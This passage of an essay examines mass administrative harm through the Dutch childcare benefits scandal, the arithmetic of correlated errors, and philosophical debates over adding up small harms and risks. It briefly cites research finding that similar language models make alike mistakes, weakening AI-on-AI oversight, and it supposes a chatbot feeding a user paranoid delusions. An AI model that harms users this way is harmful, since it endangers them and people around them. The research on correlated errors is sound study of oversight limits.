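The number of children placed in care is less certain. An official analysis counted 2,090 children of recognised parents placed in care between 2015 and June 2022, 645 of whom were still in care at the end of that period. In September 2023 the government matched the names of recognised parents with requests to place children in care (Minister voor Rechtsbescherming, 2024). This confirmed 1,819 children and left another 1,754 whose files needed checking. In December 2026, EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen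 onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* mentioned recent, unofficial estimates that almost 5,000 children had been placed in care and only 5% had returned home.

Whether the affair caused these placements is also disputed. The Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, a commission that investigated the question, concluded in March 2025 that wrongful reclaims had played a large role in the families' problems and therefore in the placements (reported in Advocatie, 2025). Government statisticians had earlier found that victims' families often came under child protection measures, but saw no evidence that becoming a victim had made this more frequent.

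Both findings could be true. The model was more likely to flag single parents on low incomes, who presumably have more contact with child protection anyway, so a high rate of contact among victims is weak evidence that the scandal caused it. But the statisticians could include only parents whose files had been fully assessed, and an average over thousands of families can hide some for whom debt did lead to child protection measures. As with ChatGPT, nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

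### What the state paid for distress

The compensation scheme puts an explicit monetary value on suffering. For material damage, a recognised parent gets 25% of the amount by which the tax authority disadvantaged them. For immaterial harm, which covers distress, the parent gets €500 for every half-year that the problems lasted, from the first bad news about the benefit until the decision on compensation. This is less than €3 a day, or €9,000 for the nine years in Leysner's account.

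The payment depends on how long the trouble lasted, not how severe it was. Someone who occasionally worried about a letter gets as much per half-year as someone who became severely depressed. The rule is easy to apply because officials need only the start and end dates, not medical evidence.

For most parents, however, even the duration made no difference to the payment. Every parent the state recognises gets at least €30,000, equal to thirty years of compensation for distress at €500 per half-year. About three in five received only that minimum. The average was about €40,400, which puts the total for the first round of awards at roughly €1.8 billion.

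Children receive a lump sum of €2,000 to €10,000, depending on how old they were in July 2023. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that on 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague found the state liable for harm to three children of one victim. The children had each received between €6,000 and €8,000, which the court regarded as a helping hand rather than compensation for actual harm, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard. The court stressed that the case was exceptional and that other children would have to prove their own cases.

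Parents whose losses exceed the standard award can claim more. More than 20,000 had done so by June 2026, and the ministry expects about 26,000. *Minder beloven, meer doen*, a commission's report on why compensation had stalled, gives a similar estimate. The ministry calculated that the committee assessing actual losses would need another ten to twenty years to clear its queue, and began moving parents to faster routes, including one based on standard amounts. Another of these routes was closing about 300 claims a month in September 2026 and needed to reach at least 675, according to Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in*. The budget for the whole operation is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

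### The arithmetic of correlated failure

The parents received their letters in different years and mostly didn't know each other, but their trouble came from the same rules and often the same model. This is correlated failure, in which errors affect many people together because the same or similar systems made decisions about all of them.

Suppose that a benefits office decides about *n* people a year and wrongly ruins each of them with probability *p*. Let *r* be the correlation between any two people's outcomes. If *r* is 0, one person's misfortune tells us nothing about anyone else's. If *r* is 1, either everyone is ruined or nobody is. Then:

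expected number harmed = *np*

variance = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent errors. Each pair of people whose outcomes tend to go together adds a little more. A million people form about 500 billion pairs, so even a tiny correlation can account for most of the variance.

If *n* = 1,000,000 and *p* = 0.001, the expected number harmed is 1,000, whatever the correlation. With independent errors, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 32, so the office would harm between 900 and 1,100 people in almost every year. A correlation of *r* = 0.01 raises the standard deviation to about 3,160.

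A number that can't fall below zero can still have a standard deviation three times its mean. For example, if the office's software works and harms nobody in ten years out of eleven, but a flaw harms about 11,000 people in the other year, the average is still 1,000 a year and the correlation is about 0.01.

So sharing a system changes the spread of outcomes but leaves the expected harm alone, as long as *p* stays the same. An assessor who multiplies probability by severity will give both offices the same score. In one sense this is right. A ruined year is just as bad for a parent whether 900 or 11,000 others are having one too, so correlation gives no reason to count each person's suffering for more. (Some safety regulators do give extra weight to accidents with many deaths.)

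But institutions can often repair harm that arrives steadily, and fall behind when a lot of it arrives at once. An office that can compensate 1,500 people a year would keep up with the independent errors indefinitely. After the bad year in the other case, it would need more than seven years to clear the queue, and people would go on suffering while they waited. The Dutch compensation routes have had much the same problem.

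Correlated errors can also be easier to correct, because one change to a shared system can protect everyone at once, whereas thousands of officials who each make different mistakes need correcting one by one. When the tax authority removed nationality from the childcare model, the change applied to every later application. But someone has to notice the flaw first, and the authority had used the indicator for more than five years before removing it.

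The affair happened only once, so nobody can estimate *r* from it. The formula also applies equally to a flaw in software and a flaw in a rule. If 1,000 officials all apply the same harsh reading of a law, their decisions are correlated even if no computer is involved.

### When many institutions use the same model

Errors can also be correlated across the institutions one person deals with. If three employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, independently of each other, then one good applicant in 1,000 is rejected by all three. If all three use the same software and it makes the same mistakes each time, 100 in 1,000 are rejected by all three. Good applicants still get 0.3 wrongful rejections on average, but a tenth of them now get all the rejections.

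The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision is morally different when it is repeated at scale. An employer who rejects someone for a silly reason does not necessarily wrong them, because there are other employers, but an algorithm that applies the same reason across a whole sector can shut them out of it. The Dutch risk scores could have a similar effect once officials passed them to other teams.

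Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), showed that sharing an algorithm can do damage even when it is better than what it replaces. In their model, two employers take turns hiring from the same pool. Each individually does better using the algorithm than relying on its less accurate staff. But if both use it, the second employer picks from the same ranking, with the same errors, instead of having the candidates assessed independently. The two can end up with worse hires overall than if both had relied on their staff.

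*Picking on the Same Person?* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measured how often every system failed the same individual, compared with the rate expected if errors were independent. Systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it.

Buying from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, 2025) also found that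 models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

These are agreement rates on test questions, so 60% is not a suitable value for *r* in the formula. But they suggest that a family wrongly flagged by one agency's language model would be more likely to be flagged by another agency's, even if the two agencies had never exchanged data.

### Bureaucracy without AI

An obvious objection is that governments have caused suffering on this scale for as long as they have had bureaucracies. The Dutch case strongly supports this objection. The reclaims were so large because of a strict reading of the law, people carried out the checks, and the tax authority could have done all this with paper files. If the harm belongs in a separate category, that category should probably cover all mass administrative harm, with AI as one cause.

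The model did not obviously increase the number of checks either. Staff time limited that number, and officials checked 79,000 people over six years, or about 13,000 a year. Automation made it easy to search every application each month and direct the checks at people with particular characteristics. Many of them were poor or single parents, who had the least money to live on while a payment was late and were least able to repay a debt. Checking the same number of randomly chosen families would probably have caused less distress.

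Automation also made it harder for parents to challenge being selected. If a parent asked why the tax authority had picked her, the official handling her case didn't know. The score was also easy to copy, so other teams could treat it as a sign of fraud, although the model had only estimated the chance of a mistake.

Today, a language model that could read the parents' documents and draft the decisions would remove the limit set by staff time. A tax authority could then apply an equally strict rule to all 583,000 households, and it would find small mistakes in many of their documents.

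## The transmitter room and whether many small harms add up

Adding up the distress of 43,753 Dutch parents, or of 60,000 chatbot users, makes sense only if the suffering of separate people combines into one quantity. Risk assessors mostly assume that it does, but some moral philosophers question this. Philosophers have argued for about fifty years over whether the combined harms of several people can outweigh the harm to someone else, which they call aggregation. They usually use invented cases in which one person faces a terrible harm and many others each face a minor one.

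### Jones and the football match

One of the best-known cases comes from T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones's arm is trapped under fallen electrical equipment in a television station's transmitter room. The equipment has crushed his hand and keeps giving him extremely painful shocks. Nobody can free him without turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. A World Cup match with an hour left is on air, and many people are watching. His injury won't get worse if he waits.

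Scanlon thinks the station should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. Someone who adds up harms can't agree to that without knowing how many there are. Suppose an hour of shocks is 10,000 units of harm and missing a quarter of an hour of football is 0.01. With half a million viewers, the losses total 5,000 and Jones is rescued, but with two million they total 20,000 and he has to wait. Different values would change the break-even point, but as long as each viewer loses something, a large enough audience would outweigh Jones's suffering.

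Scanlon refuses to add up the viewers' losses because of his general theory of right and wrong, which holds that an act is wrong if anyone could reasonably reject the principles that would permit it. The objections have to come from individuals on their own behalf. Jones can object to a principle that leaves him in agony for an hour, and his objection is much stronger than that of a viewer who would otherwise miss fifteen minutes of the match. The viewers' objections can't be combined into one stronger than his, because no single person misses two million quarter-hours.

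The case is an imperfect test of whether small harms add up, though. Bertram (2006) quoted it in a blog post, *Philosophers and the World Cup*, and doubted that most people would share Scanlon's verdict. One of his readers pointed out that the rescue saves Jones from a harm, while the viewers only go without a benefit. People may side with Jones because they care more about harms than about missed benefits, or because he is so much worse off than any viewer. Someone can give extra weight to the worse off and still add up harms and benefits across people. Parfit (2003), in *Justifiability to each person*, made the related criticism that Scanlon's restriction to individual objections works badly when some people start out worse off than others.

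Scanlon has become less sure of the underlying theory. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), he wrote that it may well have been a mistake to develop a specific moral theory from the idea of justifying our actions to others.

### Nobody suffers the sum

John Taurek made an earlier and more radical argument against adding in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagines a drug that could save either one man, David, who needs all of it, or five other people who need a fifth each. If he had no special tie to any of them, Taurek would flip a coin, and he would do the same if the choice were between David and fifty people.

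His reason is that a loss matters because of what it means to the person who bears it. If five people die, none of them loses more than he would have by dying alone. Taurek thought the same about pain. "Suffering is not additive in this way", he wrote, and many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone having a migraine. He did not think people matter in the way that his possessions do. If he could save either five objects or a sixth of equal value from a fire, he would save the five, because together they are worth five times as much to him.

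He also asked the reader to imagine a crowd, each of whom will suffer some pain unless you agree to suffer a worse one. No member of the crowd could decently ask you to do this for his own sake, and Taurek thought it no more decent for them to ask for the sake of the group.

Nobody feels the sum of many people's small harms, but it is less clear that this settles whether the harms add up. A woman who has a headache on each of three days never feels three headaches at once, yet three are worse than one. Taurek could reply that they are worse for her, whereas nobody in a crowd is worse off because the others have headaches too. The disagreement is therefore over whether one outcome can be worse than another overall, and not only worse for particular people. Taurek said he could give no satisfactory account of what "worse, period" would mean.

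Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate ethics*, pointed out that Taurek's premises also imply that a bystander who could save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm has no duty to save the life. Taurek accepted this implication in his own paper, but many readers will take it as a reason to reject his premises.

If Taurek is right, a death toll is no better a measure of severity than a total of distress, because each of fifty people who die suffers only one death. Any scale that ranks fifty deaths above one already adds up harms across people. An assessor therefore can't use Taurek's argument to leave out the distress of 60,000 people while still counting deaths.

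### Headaches, lives and dust specks

The philosopher Alastair Norcross accepts the conclusion that Scanlon and Taurek want to avoid. In *Comparing Harms* (1997), he argues that consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, should agree that some finite number of mild headaches is worse than one death. A mild ankle sprain may be worse than a mild headache, but billions of mild headaches are surely worse than one sprain. In the same way, enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle. Norcross continues through worse and worse injuries until he reaches a kind of mutilation that is worse than one death if enough people suffer it. If every comparison holds, enough mild headaches are worse than one death.

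Someone could reject the top step of the chain by insisting that one death is worse than any number of lesser misfortunes. Norcross replies that this person would have to prefer the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe to a single death.

Or someone could accept each comparison but deny that together they rank the outcomes from best to worst. Norcross illustrates this with a runaway trolley that can take one of three tracks. On the left track it kills one person, on the middle track it breaks a million people's legs, and on the right track it gives ten billion people a mild headache. Suppose the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death. Then whichever track the driver chooses, another would have been better.

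In *Aggregating harms* (2008), Carlson objects that Norcross's main argument rests on a false assumption, and that an analogy Norcross uses to make the conclusion easier to accept is dubious. Norcross gives another argument in *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), based on small risks of death spread over millions of people.

The most extreme version of the problem comes from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Torture vs. Dust Specks* (2007) offers a choice between torturing one person for fifty years and putting a speck of dust into the eyes of 3^^^3 people. That number is far too large to write out. It is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) about 7.6 trillion threes high. Yudkowsky stipulated that the specks cause no car crashes or other further harm, and he would choose the torture.

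Yudkowsky (2008), in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, distrusts the opposite reaction because people are bad at responding to quantity. They will pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one, and in an Israeli experiment they gave more to treat one sick child than to treat a group of eight that included that child. Nobody concludes from this that a child is worth less as part of a group. If the value of saving one life doesn't depend on how many other people are alive, then saving three lives is worth three times as much as saving one, and three specks are likewise three times as bad as one.

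Those experiments are good evidence that people misjudge large totals, but they don't show that specks in different people's eyes add up to a total, which Taurek denied. The objection about vast numbers also has less force against Scanlon, whose case needs no more people than a television audience. Mann (2026) defends the refusal to add small harms against the objection that it rests on intuitions that are unreliable for vast numbers. *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) takes Yudkowsky's side.

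### Fifty small steps

Norcross's chain is easier to judge with numbers in it. Start with one person whose suffering has severity 100. At each step, severity falls by 10% and the number of sufferers rises tenfold. After *n* steps:

severity = 100 × 0.9ⁿ

people = 10ⁿ

| Steps | Severity for each | People | Severity × people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 2 | 81 | 100 | 8,100 |
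| 10 | 35 | 10 billion | about 350 billion |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10⁵⁰ | about 5 × 10⁴⁹ |

The argument relies on two premises. The first is that each step makes things worse: ten people in agony at severity 90 is worse than one person at 100, and so on down. The second is transitivity. For example, if losing a leg is worse than breaking it, and breaking it is worse than bruising it, then losing it is worse than bruising it. Together they imply that 10⁵⁰ people with something like a mild headache is worse than one person in torment. The last column grows ninefold at every step, but the argument doesn't rely on it, since that would assume the conclusion.

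Norcross and Yudkowsky accept both premises and the conclusion. Taurek would reject the first step, because none of the ten people suffers more than 90. Someone who believes that no amount of milder suffering can outweigh suffering above some threshold has to reject whichever step crosses it. With a threshold at 50, that is the seventh step, which replaces a million people at severity 53 with ten million at 48. They have to hold that the million at 53 is worse than ten million, or even ten trillion, at 48, although no sufferer could easily tell the two severities apart. A blurred threshold would be less arbitrary, but at some step within the blurred range, moving to more people with slightly milder pain must still stop making things worse.

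The philosopher Larry Temkin gives up transitivity instead, and so faces something like the trolley driver's predicament. Philosophers such as Frances Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve, discussed below, can avoid it more easily because their claims are about whom to help rather than which outcome is worse. Whom one ought to help can depend on who else needs help. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, notes that one wouldn't expect "ought to be chosen over" to be transitive, and that even utilitarians should agree.

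The chain also has to reach harms as mild as headaches. If each drop in severity were half the previous one, from 100 to 95 to 92.5 and so on, severity would never fall below 90. Reducing severity by 10% at each step avoids this problem.

In practice, the tenfold chain exceeds the world's population long before the suffering becomes trivial. The tenth step needs ten billion people, more than are alive, each still suffering at 35. At the ninth step, a billion people suffer at 39, and few would be shocked by the claim that this is worse than one person suffering at 100. If the number only doubles each time, 32 steps lead to 4.3 billion people suffering at about 3.4, which is a harder case. How far the argument applies in the real world therefore depends on how many slightly milder injuries it takes to make each step convincing.

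### Counting only relevant claims

Many people would add up harms in some cases but not in others. They would save a large number of people from paralysis before saving one from death, but no number of people from mild headaches. Partial aggregation is an attempt to justify this. Scanlon himself accepts that numbers matter when a lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. Kamm's Principle of Irrelevant Utilities similarly excludes gains and losses that are too small to affect a decision when others have much more at stake. If you can save either of two dying people, and a third person's sore throat would get better if you saved the second, Kamm thinks the sore throat should not decide whom you save.

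Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, calls his version Aggregate Relevant Claims. Everyone with something at stake has a claim to help. The claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off they would otherwise be. It counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim:

count a claim of strength *s* only if *s* ≥ *k* × (strongest competing claim)

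The rescuer then satisfies the largest sum of the claims that count. The fraction *k* looks arbitrary, but Voorhoeve (2017) suggests a basis for it in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*. A claim counts if one could sympathise with the person's wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. One can sympathise with a man who would rather keep the use of his legs than save a stranger's life, but hardly with one who would let the stranger die to avoid a headache.

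A standard objection is that adding an option can change the choice between the others. Suppose 10 people with a mild impairment outweigh one with a severe impairment, and 10 with a severe impairment outweigh one death, but mild impairments are irrelevant to death. If you can save either 10 people from severe impairment or 100 from mild impairment, you should save the 100. But if you could also save a dying person instead of either group, the 100 no longer count, so you should save the 10. Voorhoeve and Kamm reply that letting someone die for the sake of mild impairments would be disrespectful, but letting them die for the sake of severe ones would not. Tomlin finds this reply convincing.

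Tomlin's own objection, which is harder to answer, concerns mixed groups. "The strongest competing claim" could mean the strongest claim anywhere in the situation or the strongest claim in the opposing group, and Tomlin shows that both readings fail.

Suppose a claim is irrelevant if it is too weak compared with the strongest claim anywhere, including one in its own group. A lifeboat crew is on its way to save 100 people from mild impairment, having rightly left 10 others to severe impairment. The crew then learns that someone in the group of 100 is dying. They speed up because they can now save a life as well, but their ethics adviser tells them to turn back. The death has made the 100 mild claims irrelevant, so the adviser compares only one death with 10 severe impairments and finds that the impairments outweigh it. Under this rule, adding a dying person to a group can make the group less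 worth saving.

Suppose instead that it means the strongest claim on the other side. One person is dying, and ten people who face severe impairment only just outweigh her. Then one person with a mild impairment joins her side, and a billion people with the same impairment join the ten. The newcomer's claim on her side counts because the worst harm on the other side is severe impairment, but the billion claims don't count because the worst harm opposing them is death. The newcomer's claim can therefore make her side outweigh the other, and the rescuers would save two people instead of the ten and the billion.

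Tomlin gave up partial aggregation after working out these cases. They matter here because AI systems nearly always harm mixed groups. A chatbot's users might include a few people in psychosis, some who are dependent on it and a great many who sleep badly.

Defenders have tried to repair the view. One idea, which Tomlin mentions, is to match claims in order. The rescuer checks whether the other side has enough relevant claims to match the strongest claim, then moves on to the next strongest. In the lifeboat case, the 10 severe impairments match the death, the 100 mild impairments then match the 10 severe ones, and the boat keeps going. Van Gils has developed a version called sequential claims-matching. Tomlin worries that once the deaths on both sides match, rescuers could choose which deaths to prevent on the basis of somebody's headache. Mann also answers Tomlin and develops new versions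 of the view that apply beyond simple cases.

Horton (2021), in *Partial aggregation in ethics*, reviews further difficulties and finds that existing versions struggle with them. According to *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, one of Horton's arguments leaves defenders with two bad options. The first is that a winning group can lose after more and stronger claims are added to it. The second is that two groups can each win separately but, when combined, lose to the combination of the two groups they beat. The paper replies that defenders can avoid the first result and accept the second.

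Tomlin also doubts that the view applies to budgets. A hospital might have $1 million, two patients who need operations that cost $500,000 each, and a billion people who need headache pills that cost a tenth of a cent each. The hospital could help any two of these people, so no one person's claim strictly competes with any other's, and Voorhoeve's rule does not determine whom to help. A regulator dividing its staff between rare attacks and common distress is in much the same position.

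### Four rules and three harms

Partial aggregation also makes a poor severity scale, because whether a harm counts depends on what the assessor compares it with, and assessors usually rate hazards one at a time. The following rules can rate a hazard on its own. *B* is how bad an outcome is, and *sᵢ* is the severity of person *i*'s suffering.

Plain sum: *B* = Σ *sᵢ*

Sum with extra weight for intense suffering: *B* = Σ *sᵢ*²

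Priority to the worst off: *B* = the largest *sᵢ*, with the number of people at that level as a tie-breaker

Threshold *T*: compare Σ *sᵢ* for everyone at or above *T*, and look at the others only if that is a tie

Let a severe injury have severity 100, a moderate one 10 and a trivial one 0.05, and put the threshold at 50.

| Rule | One severe injury | 1,000 moderate injuries | A million trivial injuries | Order, worst first |
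|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 100 | 10,000 | 50,000 | Trivial, moderate, severe |
| Extra weight | 10,000 | 100,000 | 2,500 | Moderate, severe, trivial |
| Worst off | 100 | 10 | 0.05 | Severe, moderate, trivial |
| Threshold at 50 | 100 above | 10,000 below | 50,000 below | Severe, trivial, moderate |

Four rules rank the same injuries in four different orders. Voorhoeve's rule, with *k* at one-twentieth, would agree with the extra-weight rule here, since moderate injuries are relevant to the severe one and trivial injuries are relevant to neither. But with more than 4 million trivial injuries, the extra-weight rule ranks them above the severe injury, and with more than 40 million, above the moderate ones as well, while Voorhoeve's rule never ranks them above either, however many there are.

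The plain sum and the extra-weight rule differ less than they seem to. If an assessor rated the severe injury at 10,000, the moderate at 100 and the trivial at 0.0025, a plain sum would give exactly the same results as the extra-weight rule. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the scale. Temkin gives a version of the spectrum argument in which torture scores 100 and an uncomfortable limp about 11. He judges two days of torture worse than 5.6 years of the limp, and takes this as evidence against adding. Norcross answers that torture is far more than nine times as bad as a limp. He says that even the pain of tearing his ankle ligaments was more than nine times worse than the limp he had while recovering. If the scale reflected this, the sum might well rank the torture as worse too.

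No finite rescaling can reproduce the other two rules for every possible number of people. Strict priority to the worst off ranks one person at 100 above a billion people at 99. Tomlin thinks refusing to aggregate is the least plausible position, because it would mean letting a billion people become paralysed to save one life.

The threshold rule is less extreme, and it suits people drawn to suffering-focused ethics, which gives priority to preventing suffering. The ranking depends heavily on where the threshold lies. If it is at 8 instead of 50, the 1,000 moderate injuries become the worst of the three. Yudkowsky objects more generally that some possible action always has a tiny chance of preventing a severe harm, so if severe harms had absolute priority, lesser ones would never influence any decision. He credits the computer scientist Peter Norvig with making the point about Isaac Asimov's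 fictional robots, whose First Law forbids harm to humans. If that law really came first, the other two would never affect the robots' behaviour. A health ministry that followed the threshold rule strictly would never spend anything on insomnia. The rule's defenders can say that very small probabilities don't count, but then they need a cut-off for probability as well.

### Number or intensity

None of these rules puts a harm in a separate category because of how many people it affects. Both sums count the millionth person as much as the first, and priority to the worst off uses numbers only to break ties. The threshold rule and partial aggregation do put some harms in a separate category, but on the basis of intensity, either in absolute terms or compared with what someone else faces.

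A rule that made number special would have to look something like this:

*B* = *s* × *n*ᵃ, with *a* greater than 1

With *a* at 1.5, 10,000 people at severity 1 score 1,000,000. If the same people count as 100 separate groups of 100, each group scores 1,000 and the total is only 100,000, although nothing has changed for any of them. The assessor would have to decide whether a chatbot that upsets people in fifty countries does one harm or fifty, and the score would depend on that decision. There may be good reasons to worry more when many people suffer at once. For example, compensation offices fall behind, as the Dutch ones did, and people suffer longer. A plain sum includes this extra suffering as long as someone counts it.

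Temkin separates intensity from the number of people affected by comparing two lives of the same enormous length. One contains two years of excruciating torture, and the other an annoying hangnail throughout. Temkin thinks the life with the hangnail is better, and at first most people probably agree. Because a single person bears all the suffering in each life, Taurek's point that nobody suffers the sum doesn't apply, and nobody gains at another's expense. If people still prefer the hangnail, they are responding to the intensity of the torture.

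Norcross doubts that we can trust this reaction. With enough steps in the chain, the lives would last 32 million years, and two years of such a life is equivalent to 2.6 minutes of an eighty-year life. Ten seconds of torture every five years would add up to about the same, and he thinks that would clearly not be worse than a lifelong hangnail. The dispute is about intensity and duration, not the number of people.

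Tomlin notes that although one minor ailment may not be relevant when weighed against a death, a lifetime of untreated minor ailments may be. So an assessor should add up what happens to each person over the whole period before comparing people. One bad night is trivial next to an injury, but a year of bad nights, anxiety and lost friends probably isn't, so most partial aggregationists could let the harm to the 60,000 chatbot users outweigh the harm to the 60 people hurt in the attack. Hardly anyone except Taurek would hesitate to add together the harms to Dutch parents who lost their homes or their health.

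Refusing to add small harms together would matter more for something like an AI feature that irritates a billion people for five seconds a day. Each person would be irritated for about half an hour a year, and the total would be roughly 58,000 years of irritation annually.

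## Mass vaccination and small risks spread over many people

At the television station, everyone knows that Jones is the person in pain. A company releasing a chatbot, or a government approving a vaccine, may know that a few people will be badly hurt but not which ones. Each person then faces a tiny risk, which an assessor can treat as a tiny harm to everyone exposed or as a grave harm to the few who will be hurt.

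### Three vaccines

Much of the debate about such risks uses cases from Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and only one type of vaccine can be produced. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) sets out three options. With Vaccine 1, every child survives, but the virus permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. With Vaccine 2, each child independently has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but does nothing for the other 1,000, whom doctors have already identified by their genes.

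Judging a policy ex ante means looking at each person's prospects before anyone acts, so a one-in-a-thousand risk of death supports a complaint only a thousandth as strong as certain death would. Judging it ex post means looking at what each person ends up with. Under Scanlon's theory, complaints can't be added together, and the right policy is the one whose strongest individual complaint is weakest.

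| Vaccine | Outcome | Strongest complaint ex ante | Strongest complaint ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child has a paralysed leg | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| 2 | About 1,000 unknown children die | A 0.1% risk of death | Death |
| 3 | 1,000 known children die | Certain death | Death |

Judged ex ante, by each child's prospects beforehand, Vaccine 2 is best and Vaccine 3 is worst. Judged ex post, by what actually happens to the children, Vaccine 1 is best, whether or not anyone can identify the children who die under the other two.

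Frick defends choosing Vaccine 2 by considering one child at a time, such as Clara. On Rüger's illustrative scale, a healthy life is worth 10, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives Clara 8 and Vaccine 2 gives her an expected 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so a guardian who cared only about her would choose Vaccine 2. The same is true for each of the million children. Whatever happens, the government can tell every family that it did what was best for their child, given what it knew, which it couldn't tell the 1,000 families under Vaccine 3.

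If Clara died, she would have no complaint about the choice. Frick asks why a child who dies after the same gamble should have a complaint just because other children faced it too. Scanlon originally judged policies ex post, but later changed his position and credited an early version of Frick's paper.

Ex post assessment could also forbid too much. Building bridges and flying aeroplanes will kill someone sooner or later, and the victim's complaint is stronger than that of any traveller who would have had to take a longer route without the bridge or flight. The legal scholar Barbara Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concludes that many of the alternatives to adding up harms are themselves forms of aggregation, and that the rest would rule out all action if applied to everyday risky conduct.

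### The mine and the two boys

Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019) recounts an early argument for the ex post view from Sophia Reibetanz's *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998). A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains an unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. Only you can clear it, but going out in the bad weather would give you pneumonia. The explosion would be ten times as bad for the victim as pneumonia for you. Ex ante, each labourer's complaint is 10 × 1/100 = 0.1 against your 1, so you may stay in bed. Reibetanz thinks this is wrong, because you know that someone will suffer the full injury, and not knowing who it will be is no reason to discount it.

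In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) reach a similar conclusion from a principle of rationality. Adam and Bill are ten years old and about to go blind. Teresa, a stranger, can give them only one of two medicines. The first leaves both boys with a considerable visual impairment, scored at 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The second restores one boy's sight completely and leaves the other severely impaired (0.65), and each boy has a 50% chance of being the one cured. The second medicine gives each boy an expected 0.825, so it is better for both ex ante.

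But Teresa would choose the first medicine if she knew that Bill would be the unlucky one, because she gives extra weight to whoever is worse off. She would also choose it if she knew that Adam would be the unlucky one. Since she would make the same choice whatever she learned, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that she should make it now.

The argument assumes that Teresa would favour the worse-off boy once she knew who he was. Someone who cared only about the total would choose the gamble anyway (1.65 against 1.6). The argument also doesn't apply to Clara. With full information, her guardian would choose Vaccine 2 if it was going to work and Vaccine 1 if it wasn't, so there is no single answer to act on in advance.

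Rüger's own example makes the ex ante view look stranger. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. He will either shoot into the one weak box, made of ordinary glass, and kill the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose thicker glass will stop the bullets but crack and disfigure the people inside. A disfigured hostage's life is worth 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, a theory that does not add up different people's complaints requires you to save her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one, each hostage has slightly better prospects if the villain shoots into it (an expected value of about 9.62 rather than 9.52), so the ex ante view implies that you should let the person inside die. Rüger cannot see why opaque boxes should change the answer.

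The problem gets worse when more people are involved. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, describes a lottery that will kill 800 of eight million New Yorkers. You can save either those 800 or a Californian named Ted. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-ten-thousand risk, so strictly applying the ex ante view would mean saving Ted. Frick avoids this by treating complaints as only one part of morality, alongside reasons to improve people's wellbeing. Francis replies that if those other reasons give the right answer here, it's unclear what purpose the complaints serve.

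### A service with 800 million users

Suppose that a service has *n* = 800 million users and that each independently runs a risk of *p* = 0.000001 of grave harm from using it, such as a psychosis from which they never recover. (OpenAI's weekly rates of apparent distress are far higher, but they don't show how much of it ChatGPT caused.)

expected victims = *np* = 800

chance of no victims = (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e⁻⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻³⁴⁷

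The actual number of victims will almost certainly be between 700 and 900. If each victim loses the equivalent of forty good years, each user's expected loss is 21 minutes. Ex ante, nobody who gets more than 21 minutes' worth of good from the service has a complaint. Ex post, about 800 people have each lost forty years, and anyone who refuses to add up small benefits cannot say that the combined convenience of all the other users outweighs even one of those losses.

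An assessor who adds up expected harms gets about 32,000 lost years either way. On the ex post view, however, the number of users matters. With a thousand users, the chance of any victim is only 0.1%, and many defenders of the view would heavily discount the potential victim's complaint. With 800 million users, each facing the same risk as before, at least one victim is practically certain, and that person's complaint counts in full. This gives people who hold the ex post view, but not others, a reason to treat mass harm as different in kind and not merely larger.

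Suppose Bill alone holds a ticket in a lottery that kills the winner, and his chance of winning is one in a hundred million. Francis thinks we could leave him in it to spare 99 million other people a broken finger, and that it would be a mistake to treat his claim to be saved as stronger just because millions of others hold tickets too.

Frick's defence of Vaccine 2 also depends on each child getting both the benefit and the risk. If a chatbot convinces a man that his wife is poisoning him, she is also in danger, though she may never have used the chatbot. The company cannot tell her that it did what was best for her.

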